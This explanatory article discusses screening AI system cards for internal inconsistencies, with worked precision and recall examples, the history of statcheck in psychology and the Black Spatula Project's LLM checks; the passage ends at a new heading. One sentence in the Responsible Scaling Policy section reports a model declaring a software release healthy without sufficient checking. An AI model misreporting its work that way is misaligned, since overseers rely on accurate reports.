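# Automated and LLM-assisted error screening of AI model cards and system cards

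## What system cards contain and what an error screen does

A model card describes a machine-learning model's intended use, test results and limits. A system card is a longer document that frontier developers (leading AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI) publish with a model release, covering capability tests, safety tests and safeguards. Automated error screening uses software to find numbers, labels and statements in such a document that contradict each other. Since 2015, psychologists have had software that screens the statistics in their papers, and since 2024 several projects have begun using large language models to screen scientific papers more generally. Whether the same approach could become a routine check on system cards depends first on what the cards contain.

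### From two pages to three hundred

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that developers release a one- to two-page record with each trained model. Commercial face-recognition systems had failed disproportionately on darker-skinned women, and people discovered the problem only after the systems were in use. The template has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. One of the two sample cards describes a model that detects smiles in photographs and breaks down its error rates by age and gender.

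Most model cards have stayed short. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports a median length of about 238 words across 1,247,149 cards on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A third of the models there had no card. Zhang, Li and colleagues note in *MetaGAI* (2026) that many of these developers lack the capacity to keep up rigorous documentation, and that handwritten cards are often incomplete and inconsistent.

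The term "system card" has a separate origin. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced a prototype system card for how Instagram ranks posts in the feed. Meta reasoned that a product usually combines several models with other software, so describing one model doesn't fully explain what the product does. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration drew the same distinction in *AI System Disclosures* (2024) and found that actual cards vary greatly in breadth and depth. For instance, Meta's card for LLaMA gave the share of training data from each source, while its card for Llama 2 named no specific sources.

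Frontier developers now use the term "system card" more loosely. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, an essay from The AI Research Center, notes that one organisation's system card may describe the architecture of an application, while another's may describe a family of models along with its evaluations, safeguards and release decision. Anthropic's cards are of the second kind. Google DeepMind still calls its document for Gemini 3 Pro a model card.

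System cards have grown quickly. OpenAI's card for GPT-4, from March 2023, had 60 pages, according to *GPT-4*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had about 120, nearly three times as many as its predecessor, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *System Card* (2025). Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) reported 244 pages for Claude Mythos in April 2026. By June, the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had reached 319, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong review whose author regularly reads these cards and reports skipping parts of this one. Part of the growth comes from safety evaluations and risk assessments, which now fill much of a frontier card. The original template has no dedicated structure for them, according to *EvalCards* (2025).

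### The contents of one card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two configurations of the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards for general use, and Mythos has some of those safeguards lifted for vetted partners. The page counts below come from the card's table of contents.

| Part of the card | Pages | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Front matter and introduction | 14 | Changelog, executive summary, training data |
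| Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations | 42 | Chemical and biological risk, automated AI research, alignment risk |
| Cyber | 12 | Tests of hacking ability, attempts to break the safeguards |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias |
| Agentic safety | 11 | Misuse of AI agents, malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads |
| Alignment assessment | 119 | Behavioural audits, honesty, awareness of being tested, analysis of model internals |
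| Model welfare assessment | 34 | Interviews with the model, its preferences between tasks |
| Capabilities | 56 | Benchmark scores in coding, science, finance, medicine and other fields |
| Appendix | 13 | Interview results, a blocklist for one benchmark |

The material combines benchmark scores, descriptions of specific failures and risk judgements. The capabilities part has twenty subsections, most of which report scores on one or more benchmarks in tables and plots. The part on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for catastrophic risks, describes five cases in which the model fell short of a human researcher. In one, it reported a software release as healthy without checking sufficiently. In the same part, Anthropic judges that the model could help with known chemical and biological weapons (a level it labels CB-1) but stays below the threshold for novel ones (CB-2),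 and says the second judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

Important statements appear in several places. The executive summary gives the conclusion about overall alignment risk on page 3, and the contents list shows headings for that risk on pages 54 and 56. An author who revises the conclusion late has to find every copy. Edits after publication add to this work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a web page with numbered tables and figures, opens with a changelog, the list of corrections and updates that some developers put at the front of a card. The changelog has entries for three dates in the card's first month.

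The developer writes the card and its own staff run most of the tests. Anthropic states in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 that it ran every evaluation in-house except where it names an external tester. Specialist teams summarise their findings on dangerous capabilities in a report, another internal team critiques it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decide which level of safeguards applies. Figures for competitors' models mostly come from the competitors' own publications or from public leaderboards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, so some numbers in a card are copied from other documents. Outside testers also take part, though their work may take up little of the text. In its *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute counted two pages of external evaluations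 in the Claude 4 card.

Outsiders rarely see the model's individual answers, the grading code or the logs of each run. There can be good reasons to withhold these, and the AI Research Center essay lists security, privacy, intellectual property and the risk of misuse. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* argues that when a card does not connect a measured behaviour to the safety claim that rests on it, the public has a summary of the company's judgement and can trace it only part of the way back to the record behind it. Mitchell and colleagues warned in 2018 that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its creators.

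Anyone can still examine the document itself. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at the research institute Simula, does this without testing any model. It assesses the card's transparency and verifiability against earlier cards from Anthropic and others. An error screen has the narrower task of comparing parts of the same card with each other.

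### Kinds of internal inconsistency

An internal inconsistency occurs when two statements, numbers, labels or figures in one document cannot both be right. Six kinds matter most for system cards. The examples are invented, but Anthropic's changelogs for 2026 include real mistakes of several of these kinds.

| Kind | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Text against table | The text gives a coding score of 71.2%; the table has 72.1% for the same run. |
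| Caption against plot | The caption identifies the blue bars as the new model; the legend identifies them as the old one. |
| Total against parts | A test has "400 questions": 150 in biology, 150 in chemistry and 110 in physics. |
| Percentage against count | The model solved 37 of 50 tasks (78%). |
| Summary against body | A risk is "low" in the executive summary and "moderate" in the risk section. |
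| Cross-reference against target | A sentence points to Section 4.3 for child safety, which is in Section 4.2. |

A rule-based check works well for sums and percentages. It is a fixed program that recomputes or compares numbers and always gives the same answer for the same input. Comparing a summary with the forty pages it summarizes requires reading, so a screen would use an LLM checker, a pipeline in which a large language model reads the document and lists alleged errors.

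Two different scores for what looks like the same test do not always conflict. Developers save snapshots of a model during training. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card generally reports results for the final model, but many of its dangerous-capability results come from whichever snapshot scored highest. The same card covers the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in its capabilities section and a hard subset of that benchmark in its autonomy section, more than 160 pages later. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, some evaluations concern the version with full safeguards and others the version without them. A checker that misses such a qualification will report a false error. The risk is greater when someone compares different cards, since OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores it published at launch.

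### Consistent, true, justified

An error screen directly checks whether a system card is consistent, but not whether its numbers are true or its conclusions are justified.

Suppose a wrong setting in the test software gives a model 60% on a medical benchmark when a proper run would have given 66%. If the text, table and summary all give the figure as 60%, the card is consistent but wrong. Finding the mistake requires checking the test configuration or running the test again. OpenAI's September 2026 revision of health scores for GPT-6 Astra, after a misconfiguration, was a correction of this type. By contrast, when two numbers in a card cannot both be right, at least one of them must be wrong, though the contradiction alone does not show which.

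An error screen is even less able to establish whether a conclusion is justified. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the risk conclusions in Anthropic's card of November 2026. Mowshowitz agrees that the model stays below the CB-2 threshold, tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low, and objects to the decision that the model does not trigger a threshold named Autonomy Threat Model 2. The objection draws on an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Comparing one page of the card with another would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what the evidence shows.

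A screen can still help a little with both questions. If the summary rates a risk lower than the body does, the card's own analysis doesn't support the conclusion most people will read, whether or not that conclusion is correct.

### Measuring how well a screen works

A flag is one alleged error that a screening tool reports, before anyone has checked it. Every checkable item in a card falls into one of four groups: real errors the tool flags (true positives, TP), correct items it flags (false positives, FP, or false alarms), real errors it misses (false negatives, FN), and correct items it leaves alone (true negatives, TN).

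A card might print 100 percentages beside their counts, with 5 of the percentages wrong. If a tool raises 8 flags, 4 on errors and 4 on correct items, it has 4 true positives (TP), 4 false positives (FP), 1 false negative (FN) and 91 true negatives (TN).

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of checkable items that are wrong before any screening | (TP + FN) / all items | 5/100 = 5% |
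| Precision | Share of flags that turn out to be real errors | TP / (TP + FP) | 4/8 = 50% |
| Recall | Share of real errors that the tool flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 4/5 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | Share of correct items that the tool wrongly flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 4/95 ≈ 4.2% |

The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with one minus precision, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. In the example they are 4.2% and 50%. The tool misjudges few of the correct items, but correct items outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, and so half of its flags are false alarms. The general relation is:

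precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

With the same recall and false-positive rate, a base rate of 1% would lower precision to about 16%. The same tool can therefore have lower precision on a carefully edited card than on a carelessly edited one, so a precision figure from one collection of documents does not carry over to another.

The four measures also differ in how hard they are to obtain. To measure precision, someone checks the flags and counts the correct ones. Measuring recall requires knowing which errors the tool missed, so researchers often use planted errors, which they insert on purpose. The base rate and the false-positive rate require a count of checkable items. The count is simple for percentages with raw numbers beside them but rather arbitrary for prose, where almost any two sentences could in principle contradict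 each other.

### Screening and verification

Screening produces a list of flags, which people must then verify. The two jobs need different resources and different people. The cost of screening depends mostly on the length of the card and the price of computing. The verification burden is the human time and expertise needed to decide which flags are real, and it rises with the number of flags. A tool set to report every possible error, however unlikely, will have higher recall but leave more work for the verifier.

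For each flag, the verifier has to read both passages in the card and check that they concern the same model version, test and settings. This can take seconds or require a specialist, depending on the flag. A second pass by a language model may shorten the list, but a person should still confirm an alleged error before anyone sends it to a developer or publishes it, because a false accusation wastes the developer's time and damages the screener's credibility.

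An outsider also cannot always tell which of two inconsistent numbers is wrong, even with better software. If a card reports 37 of 50 as 78%, anyone can confirm that there is a mistake, because 37 of 50 is 74%. But 39 of 50 is 78%, so the mistake may be in the count or the percentage, and only someone with access to the results of the run can check.

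## 2015 to 2024: statcheck screens the statistics of published psychology papers

Psychologists report most of their statistical tests as a short string such as "t(58) = 1.91, p < .05". The first two numbers determine the p-value, so anyone can check the reported one without seeing the data. statcheck, a free program for the statistical language R, searches a paper for such strings and checks each one.

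In *Making error detection easier*, Michèle Nuijten traces statcheck to 2011, when the psychologists Jelte Wicherts and Marjan Bakker began checking published results by hand after finding so many errors in a paper in a top journal that they suspected a general problem. In an interview for APS's *The Integrity of Psychological Research*, Nuijten recalled that they checked more than a thousand p-values this way, which was slow and error-prone. Sacha Epskamp, then a master's student in Amsterdam, read one of their papers and automated the procedure. Nuijten joined him and later took over maintaining the program.

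### How statcheck checks one result

The string reports the result of a null-hypothesis significance test, the kind of test that most conclusions in psychology are based on. The number in brackets is the degrees of freedom, which depends mainly on the sample size. A comparison of two groups with 60 people in total has 58 degrees of freedom. The test statistic, here t = 1.91, measures how large the observed difference is relative to random variation in the data. The p-value is the probability of a test statistic at least that extreme if there were no real difference. By convention, psychologists call a result significant when p is below .05.

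*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) describes statcheck's procedure in four steps. First, the program converts the article from PDF or HTML to plain text. Some publishers insert signs such as "<" and "=" as images, which are lost when statcheck converts a PDF. Its manual, *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, therefore recommends the HTML version where both exist.

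Second, statcheck looks for results in the exact format that the American Psychological Association (APA) prescribes. It has a template for each common type of test and picks out text that matches. The templates allow some variation in spacing but no extra information. For example, statcheck skips "F(2, 70) = 4.48, MSE = 6.61, p < .02" because the MSE value breaks the pattern. It also skips most results in tables and sentences that combine two tests. The developers chose this strictness because every further reporting style would have needed its own exceptions.

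Third, the program recomputes the p-value from the test statistic and degrees of freedom. It assumes a two-tailed test, which counts differences in either direction. A one-tailed test counts only differences in the direction the researchers predicted, which halves the p-value if the observed difference is in that direction.

Fourth, statcheck compares the two p-values. It marks a mismatch as an inconsistency, and also as a gross inconsistency if only one of the values is significant. (The manual calls these "error" and "decision error".) Before flagging a mismatch, it allows for rounding and, if the user turns that option on, for one-tailed tests.

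Nuijten used the string at the start of this section as an example on the LSE Impact Blog. In the example, it supports the claim that an experimental group scored significantly higher than a control group.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Extract | A t-test with 58 degrees of freedom, t = 1.91, reported p < .05 |
| Recompute | Two-tailed p ≈ .061 |
| Allow for rounding | The unrounded t lies between 1.905 and 1.915, so p lies between about .060 and .062 |
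| Allow for a one-tailed test | p ≈ .031, which would fit the reported p < .05 |
| Classify | Gross inconsistency, unless the one-tailed exception applies |

Rounding makes no difference in this example, but it can in others. For instance, statcheck does not flag "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05", even though the p-value recomputed from t = 2.0 is .055. The reported t could have been rounded from any value between 1.95 and 2.05, which corresponds to p-values between .0498 and .0613, so the reported result could be correct.

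statcheck makes a cruder exception for one-tailed tests. It searches the whole article for "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional", and if it finds any of these words, it accepts every result that would be correct as a one-tailed test, even if the test was two-tailed. When the result of a one-tailed test goes against the prediction, the correct p-value is one minus half the two-tailed value, but statcheck flags it as an error.

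Statcheck can miss a false claim of significance. In the manual's example, an author calls a difference significant and reports "t(99) = 1.95, p = .05". The recomputed p-value is .054, which is not significant, but statcheck accepts the reported value because .054 rounds to .05. Statcheck can also flag a correct p-value when the test statistic is wrong. For example, typing F(2, 56) = 1.203 instead of 12.03 creates a gross inconsistency.

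### Errors in half of the papers

Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles published in eight psychology journals between 1985 and 2013. The program extracted 258,105 p-values from the 16,695 articles whose results it could read. Of those articles, 49.6% contained at least one inconsistency, and 12.9% contained a gross inconsistency that might have changed a conclusion. Of the p-values, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% were grossly inconsistent. In seven earlier, smaller studies, the share of inconsistent results ranged from 4.3% to 14.3%.

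The share of articles with an error depends heavily on how many numbers an article contains. Of the eight journals, the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had the highest share of articles with at least one inconsistency, 57.6%, because its articles reported more tests, about 23 each. An average of 9.0% of the p-values in its articles were inconsistent, one of the lowest rates among the journals. A document with hundreds of numbers is therefore likely to contain at least one error even when its authors have been careful.

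Most of the errors looked accidental, since an author gains nothing by reporting a p-value of .38 as .37. However, gross inconsistencies were more common among p-values reported as significant (1.56%) than among those reported as nonsignificant (0.97%). Authors reported 76.6% of their results as significant, but 74.4% were significant when recomputed. Nuijten and colleagues suggest that some authors may round down on purpose, that authors may double-check a result less carefully when they expected it, or that journals may prefer to publish papers whose errors produce significant results. The published numbers are not enough to tell which of these explanations is right. The study also found no sign that errors were becoming more common, and error rates were stable or falling in the journals with data for the whole period.

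### Fifty thousand reports on PubPeer

The 2015 study reported totals and named no individual papers. In August 2016 one of its authors, Chris Hartgerink, a PhD student at Tilburg University, published results for individual papers. His dataset, *688,112 statistical results*, came from 167,318 articles from four publishers. Statcheck could read results in 50,845 of them. Two more publishers, Wiley and Elsevier, blocked the automated collection of their articles. Hartgerink posted a report for each of the 50,845 articles on PubPeer, a website where people discuss published research, and the articles' authors received an email.

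The reports appeared on PubPeer whether or not statcheck had found an error. Hartgerink defended this in Retraction Watch's *Here’s why more than 50,000 psychology studies are about to have PubPeer*, arguing that discussion of published papers too often consists only of criticism and that sound work deserves public endorsement too. He also thought readers would benefit and authors could correct their mistakes. He stressed that someone should always check the program's results by hand.

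Some researchers liked the idea. Motherboard reported that the psychologist Jennifer Tackett shared her clean report on Twitter and asked whether she could frame it. Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist at Oxford, was irritated to get an email about a discussion of her paper, only to learn that statcheck had found no errors in it. The program had flagged two results in another of her papers. That paper had left out a degree of freedom, which needed correcting, but the p-values appeared to be accurate.

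Bishop's main objection was that nobody had shown how often the flags were right. She told Retraction Watch that she would be content if the automated check were accurate 99% of the time, but that at 90% many people would waste time checking papers that had nothing wrong with them. She suggested checking a sample by hand and concentrating on errors that changed a paper's conclusions. A reader of the article, who had experience deploying large automated tools, proposed starting with 1,000 papers and enlarging the sample in stages, because each round would reveal rarer bugs. After some authors disputed their flags, Hartgerink acknowledged that the algorithm itself appeared to contain mistakes.

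In October, the German Psychological Society's *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors and publishes the results* (2016) formally objected to the posting. Researchers had not known that anyone was screening their papers, and they could not check or answer the results before they were posted. A false alarm could damage a researcher's reputation and was hard to remove from PubPeer. The society wanted authors to see alleged errors first and wanted false alarms taken down at once. It opposed using statcheck in scientific articles or public postings until someone established the program's error rates, but it did not object to authors checking their own manuscripts.

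The developers answered five days later in their *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (2016). They described the PubPeer project as Hartgerink's own and unrelated to the 2015 paper, although he had coauthored that paper and signed the reply. They saw value in discussing errors openly and impersonally, since their earlier private letters to authors had led to no documented corrections, and they noted that authors were free to comment on the reports. They said they had already compared statcheck with manual checks and that no known bug noticeably changed their estimates of how common errors were, but added that no diagnostic tool is completely accurate.

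This last part of the defence does not fully answer the objection. An estimate of how common errors are can be roughly right even if many individual flags are wrong, because false alarms and missed errors partly cancel out, but that does not help an author whose paper is wrongly flagged. The developers had a better argument, based on their experience with private letters, that a rule of contacting authors first may leave errors in place if the authors ignore the letters.

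### The dispute over accuracy

The society's statement drew on the work of Thomas Schmidt, a professor of experimental psychology at Kaiserslautern. His comment *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016) focused on corrected p-values. Researchers who run many tests are likely to get a significant result by chance, so they often adjust for the number of tests. One way to apply the simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, is to multiply each p-value by the number of tests. If an author runs three tests, gets p = .012 for one and properly reports .036, statcheck recomputes .012 and flags the result.

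The Greenhouse-Geisser and Huynh-Feldt corrections, used in studies that measure the same people repeatedly, reduce the degrees of freedom when the data violate an assumption of the test. Authors often print the corrected p-value with the original degrees of freedom, so the numbers no longer match. A psychologist commenting on Retraction Watch's article reported that this explained nearly all the flags on two of their papers, and complained that statcheck flagged papers that made a necessary correction but cleared those that left it out.

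The developers had known about the problem but thought it was small. In 2015 they searched the 30,717 articles in their sample for the word "Bonferroni" and found it in only 96. Their follow-up study, *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), found that corrections were more common than they had estimated, but they maintained that these corrections did not explain the high error rates in psychology as a whole.

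Schmidt and the developers disagree partly about what a flag means. When an author reports a corrected p-value with uncorrected degrees of freedom, the developers count this as a reporting inconsistency, and their manual advises authors to report numbers that match each other. Schmidt considered the same flag a false alarm because the author had done the analysis correctly. The developers are right if a flag means only that the printed numbers do not match, but a reader who sees one on PubPeer will probably think it means the author made a mistake, and in that sense Schmidt is right. A flag on a Bonferroni-adjusted p-value is a clearer false alarm, and in 2015 Nuijten and colleagues themselves described such flags as erroneous.

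The other disagreement concerns results that statcheck cannot read. In the 2015 study, Nuijten and colleagues compared the program with an earlier hand check of 49 articles and found that it had read 67.5% of the results that people had extracted. Of those it missed, 201 had another number, usually an effect size, in the middle of the reported result, and 150 were in tables. In the 2017 study, the developers reported a sensitivity (their term for recall) of 85.3% to 100%, depending on assumptions and settings, and an accuracy (the share of results classified correctly) of 96.2% to 99.9%. The 2017 figures cover only the results that statcheck could read, which Nuijten put at roughly 60% of all reported statistics.

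Schmidt replied in *Statcheck does not work: All the numbers* (2017), which also counted the unread results. A critical comment under Nuijten's blog post sets out the calculation, which assumes an error rate of about 5% among both the unread results and the others. The table shows both ways of counting, with the remaining percentages calculated from the same counts.

| | Results statcheck read | All results (estimated) |
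|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 29 | 29 |
| Correct results flagged | 19 | 19 |
| Errors missed | 5 | 27 |
| Correct results left alone | 632 | 1,045 |
| Precision | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| Recall | 85.3% | 51.8% |
| False-positive rate | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| Accuracy | 96.5% | 95.9% |
| Accuracy of a program that flags nothing | 95.0% | 95.0% |

The high accuracy in both columns barely exceeds that of a program that flags nothing. It is also easy to mistake accuracy for the share of flags that are right. Nature's *‘Spell-Checker for Statistics’ Reduces Errors in the Psychology Literature* reported in 2023 that, according to a 2017 study, statcheck "is right more than 95% of the time". In the sample above, only about 60% of its flags were right, and Bishop's question about wasted time depends on that percentage.

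Even so, a person could have found 29 of the 34 errors by checking 48 flags instead of all 685 results.

Whether results that statcheck does not read should count against it depends on its purpose. Researchers estimating how common errors are can leave out the unread results if these contain errors at about the same rate as the results it reads, and Nuijten and colleagues found no sign of a difference. An author checking whether a manuscript is free of errors has to count them, so the relevant recall is about 52%, although that figure assumes an error rate for the unread results.

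Ingmar Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested how well statcheck reads reported results, using 187 short strings. The program missed many common variations. It did not recognise results that used a semicolon instead of a comma, put degrees of freedom in square brackets, or had a comma in a large number, as in "t(1,234) = 5.6". It also ignored a string with an impossible p-value of 3.45, so a typing error can prevent statcheck from checking the result that contains it. In other cases, statcheck detected tests that were not there. For example, it read R², a measure of how well a statistical model fits the data, as the χ² of a chi-square test, and then flagged the result as wrong.

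The test strings show which formats cause problems for statcheck but not how often those formats occur in real papers. Of the 187 strings, 156 replace the name of the test with a letter of the alphabet, as in "A(12) = .3, p < .05", which few authors would report. Böschen also develops a competing program, get.stats, which detected all 187. His conclusion that statcheck fails to check most published results may hold for fields that do not use APA style, but the hand-checked psychology papers do not support it, because statcheck read 60% to 67.5% of their results.

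His objection that statcheck skips results without notice is harder to dismiss. When the program cannot read a result, it omits it from the output, and a user may take the absence of a flag as approval. As a partial remedy, the output includes an estimate of the share of p-values in the text that belonged to a complete APA-style result, which gives the user a rough idea of how much the program may have missed.

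*Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020) uses statcheck to check papers in that field. Because of the controversy over the program's false positives and false negatives, the researchers planned to review and classify its output by hand.

### Screening before publication

The developers had always intended statcheck for authors and journals as well. In September 2016, Tilburg University announced an online version for people who do not use R (*New web app spots statistical errors in academic papers*, 2016). Nuijten told Pesquisa FAPESP that *Psychological Science*, a leading journal in the field, had adopted the program for its manuscripts. PsychOpen (2017), a European publishing platform for psychology, began running statcheck on every accepted article at the start of 2017 and asked authors to correct any inconsistencies before publication.

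A false alarm does much less harm before publication. The author still has the original output, can often check the flag against it, and can explain a corrected p-value to the editor, and nobody else needs to see the flag. PsychOpen mentioned the anger over the PubPeer reports in its announcement but described checking before publication as widely accepted. The German Psychological Society had also accepted it, at least when authors did the checking.

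Nuijten and Wicherts (2024), in *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline*, tested whether the practice reduced errors. They compared two journals that had introduced statcheck, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, with two similar journals that had not, the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* and the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Their preregistered analysis covered more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 statistics from before and after the change. Both inconsistencies overall and those that changed whether a result was significant fell considerably more steeply in the journals that used statcheck.

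The comparison with other journals makes it less likely that a general improvement in psychology explains the result. But nobody assigned the journals at random, and a journal that adopts statcheck may be trying to improve in other ways. *Psychological Science*, for example, had already started awarding badges to papers with public data, which may also encourage authors to check their numbers. With only two journals on each side, such differences could affect the result. Nuijten and Wicherts describe their evidence as preliminary support.

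Böschen also points out that results can pass a journal's check because statcheck does not recognise them. An author might remove a flag by rewriting a result in a form that the program cannot read, and the uncorrected error would then drop out of any count of readable results. The study's summary gives no indication that this happened often. Checking a sample of articles from before and after adoption by hand would help rule it out.

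### What a rule-based check needs

statcheck is a rule-based check, and it depends on three features of the results it examines. The first is a standard format. Nuijten wrote that the program could in theory extend to biomedical research, provided the field had a very specific standard for reporting its statistics. Without one, a program has no reliable way to find the numbers or tell what each of them stands for. A pilot study in other social sciences had found few journals that required APA style, and the 2015 study therefore kept to psychology. Even there, the format covered only part of what authors wrote.

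The results must also contain redundant numbers. A t-value and its degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so a reported p-value can be checked against them. A p-value reported alone, such as "p = .12", can't be checked this way. GRIM, which Nuijten mentions as a similar tool, uses a different kind of redundancy to detect impossible averages. If 20 people each answer a question with a whole number, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 cannot be right.

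Finally, the calculation must have one right answer. The developers recomputed p-values in both R and Excel, and the results agreed to the tenth decimal place. Two careful people given the same t-value, degrees of freedom and type of test should also get the same p-value, apart from rounding. The program's false alarms arose largely when researchers had applied a correction or used a one-tailed test, and the printed numbers alone were not enough to determine the appropriate calculation. The missing information may appear elsewhere in the paper's prose, but searching for a few fixed words is a less reliable way to find it than reading the text.

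## December 2024 to 2025: the first projects to search papers for errors with language models

A multiplication error in the running text of a paper about black plastic household items led volunteers to try language models on published papers. Statcheck could not have caught this error, because statcheck reads only statistical tests written in one format.

### A factor of ten

Megan Liu and Erika Schreder, of the campaign group Toxic-Free Future, and Sicco Brandsma, of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, published the paper in the journal *Chemosphere* in October 2024. They measured bromine in 203 black plastic items and analysed in detail the 20 with the highest levels. Seventeen of those contained brominated flame retardants. Manufacturers add these chemicals to the casings of electronics, and recycling can carry them into kitchen tools and toys. The Atlantic ran the headline "Throw Out Your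 Black Plastic Spatula".

The paper also estimated that someone using contaminated utensils would take in 34,700 nanograms a day of the flame retardant BDE-209. The researchers compared this with the US Environmental Protection Agency's reference dose, which McGill University describes as a dose unlikely to carry any health risk. The reference dose is 7,000 nanograms a day per kilogram of body weight. For a 60-kilogram adult, that is 7,000 × 60 = 420,000 nanograms a day, but the paper gave 42,000.

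*Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’* (Liu, Brandsma and Schreder, 2024) corrected the multiplication. The paper had described the estimated intake as approaching the reference dose, and the correction put it an order of magnitude below that dose. Toxic-Free Future (2024) dates this correction to 15 December. A second corrigendum (Liu, Brandsma and Schreder, 2025) lowered the intake estimate itself.

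| Version | Estimated intake (ng/day) | Reference dose (ng/day) | Intake as a share of the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 34,700 | 42,000 | 83% |
| First correction | 34,700 | 420,000 | 8% |
| Second correction | 7,900 | 420,000 | 2% |

The researchers said both times that their conclusions stood. In *Flame Retardants in Black Plastic Spatulas Concern Scientists*, Liu told Scientific American that the comparison was there to give context. The correction leaves the main finding intact, since the items contained flame retardants either way. But a reader of the original paper would have wrongly thought that a spatula could bring someone close to the limit.

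Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, then showed that o1 could find the mistake fairly easily with a specific prompt, according to the peer-review newsletter Scalene (*Black spatula / voice reviews / upstream*, 2025). o1 was OpenAI's first reasoning model, meaning that it worked through a problem at length before answering. Mollick already knew that the paper contained an error, so the test could not show how many errors o1 would miss or falsely report in papers that nobody had examined.

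The second correction came from a human reader, a retiree who describes in *A Failed Quest* working through the paper's supplementary tables and asking the journal for a retraction. The essay argues that 34,700, which the paper called a median for kitchen utensils, was an average over all 20 analysed items, including toys and hair accessories. Liu and colleagues dispute this but have acknowledged misinterpreting a formula from a 2018 study of how flame retardants pass from utensils into hot cooking oil.

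Anyone could check the multiplication using three numbers, but to find the second error, a reader had to understand another paper's method and know which items the method applied to.

### The Black Spatula Project

Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, originally thought of trying a few prompts on 1,000 papers. A social media post about the idea spread in December 2024, and more than 250 people joined a WhatsApp group within about five days. By 12 January, according to Scalene, the project had 292 members on WhatsApp and 266 on the chat service Discord.

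The Black Spatula Project set out to learn how many errors language models can detect, how serious those errors are, and which combination of model, prompt and pipeline works best. Its list of possible errors covers mistakes in calculations, methods and citations, as well as unsupported conclusions, typos, and figures or tables that do not match the text. Several of these are internal inconsistencies that a system card can also contain.

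Volunteers ran papers through the models they had access to, including o1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, and recorded their prompts and results in shared spreadsheets. They used papers with known flaws as test material, including WithdrarXiv, a dataset of withdrawn papers. One volunteer suggested having the model first read a paper and then write its own instructions for checking it. Newman also considered asking the model the same question several times and keeping the most common answer.

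File formats caused trouble from the start. Converting a PDF to plain text loses the diagrams and can garble tables, and the volunteers worried that giving the model images of the pages would cause other problems. They recommended LaTeX, the source format of many papers in mathematics and physics, because it preserves formulas.

Early on, the project found that a peer-reviewed paper on dengue fever had grouped mild and severe cases incorrectly, and the volunteers reported the error to the paper's author. The project had analysed about 500 papers by the time Nature covered it in March 2025. heise online's *No more calculation errors?*, which summarises Nature's report, puts the cost at 15 cents to several dollars per paper, depending on the paper's length and the sequence of prompts. About 10% of the alleged errors were false alarms.

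If one flag in ten is wrong, precision is about 90%. Precision depends partly on how readily the tool flags possible errors. Newman had illustrated this in December with invented numbers, comparing two settings of a tool on 1,000 papers, 50 of which contained an important error that a careful reader could spot.

| | Tool that flags freely | Tool that flags only when certain |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 50% | 30% |
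| False-positive rate | 10% | 0.1% |
| Flawed papers flagged | 25 | 15 |
| Sound papers flagged | 95 | about 1 |
| Precision | 21% | 94% |

Newman thought the first setting could still suit authors checking their own work, who would read about five reports for each real error. It would be a poor choice for a large collection of published papers, because someone would have to separate the 25 real errors from 95 false ones. The second setting makes that sorting easy but misses 35 of the 50 flawed papers.

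The project's reported precision is well above the roughly 60% in the hand-checked statcheck sample, but the comparison is unfair because the volunteers were deliberately collecting flawed papers. If many of the 500 papers were chosen this way, precision on ordinary papers would probably be lower. heise online doesn't report how many flags experts had checked or give an estimate of recall.

Newman told Nature that the project's biggest bottleneck was finding experts to verify the alleged errors. Using an early estimate of 25 cents a paper, Newman calculated that scanning every new scientific paper would cost about $1 million a year, and scanning the previous twenty years' papers would cost about $10 million. Neither figure includes the time people would spend reading the flags.

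### YesNoError

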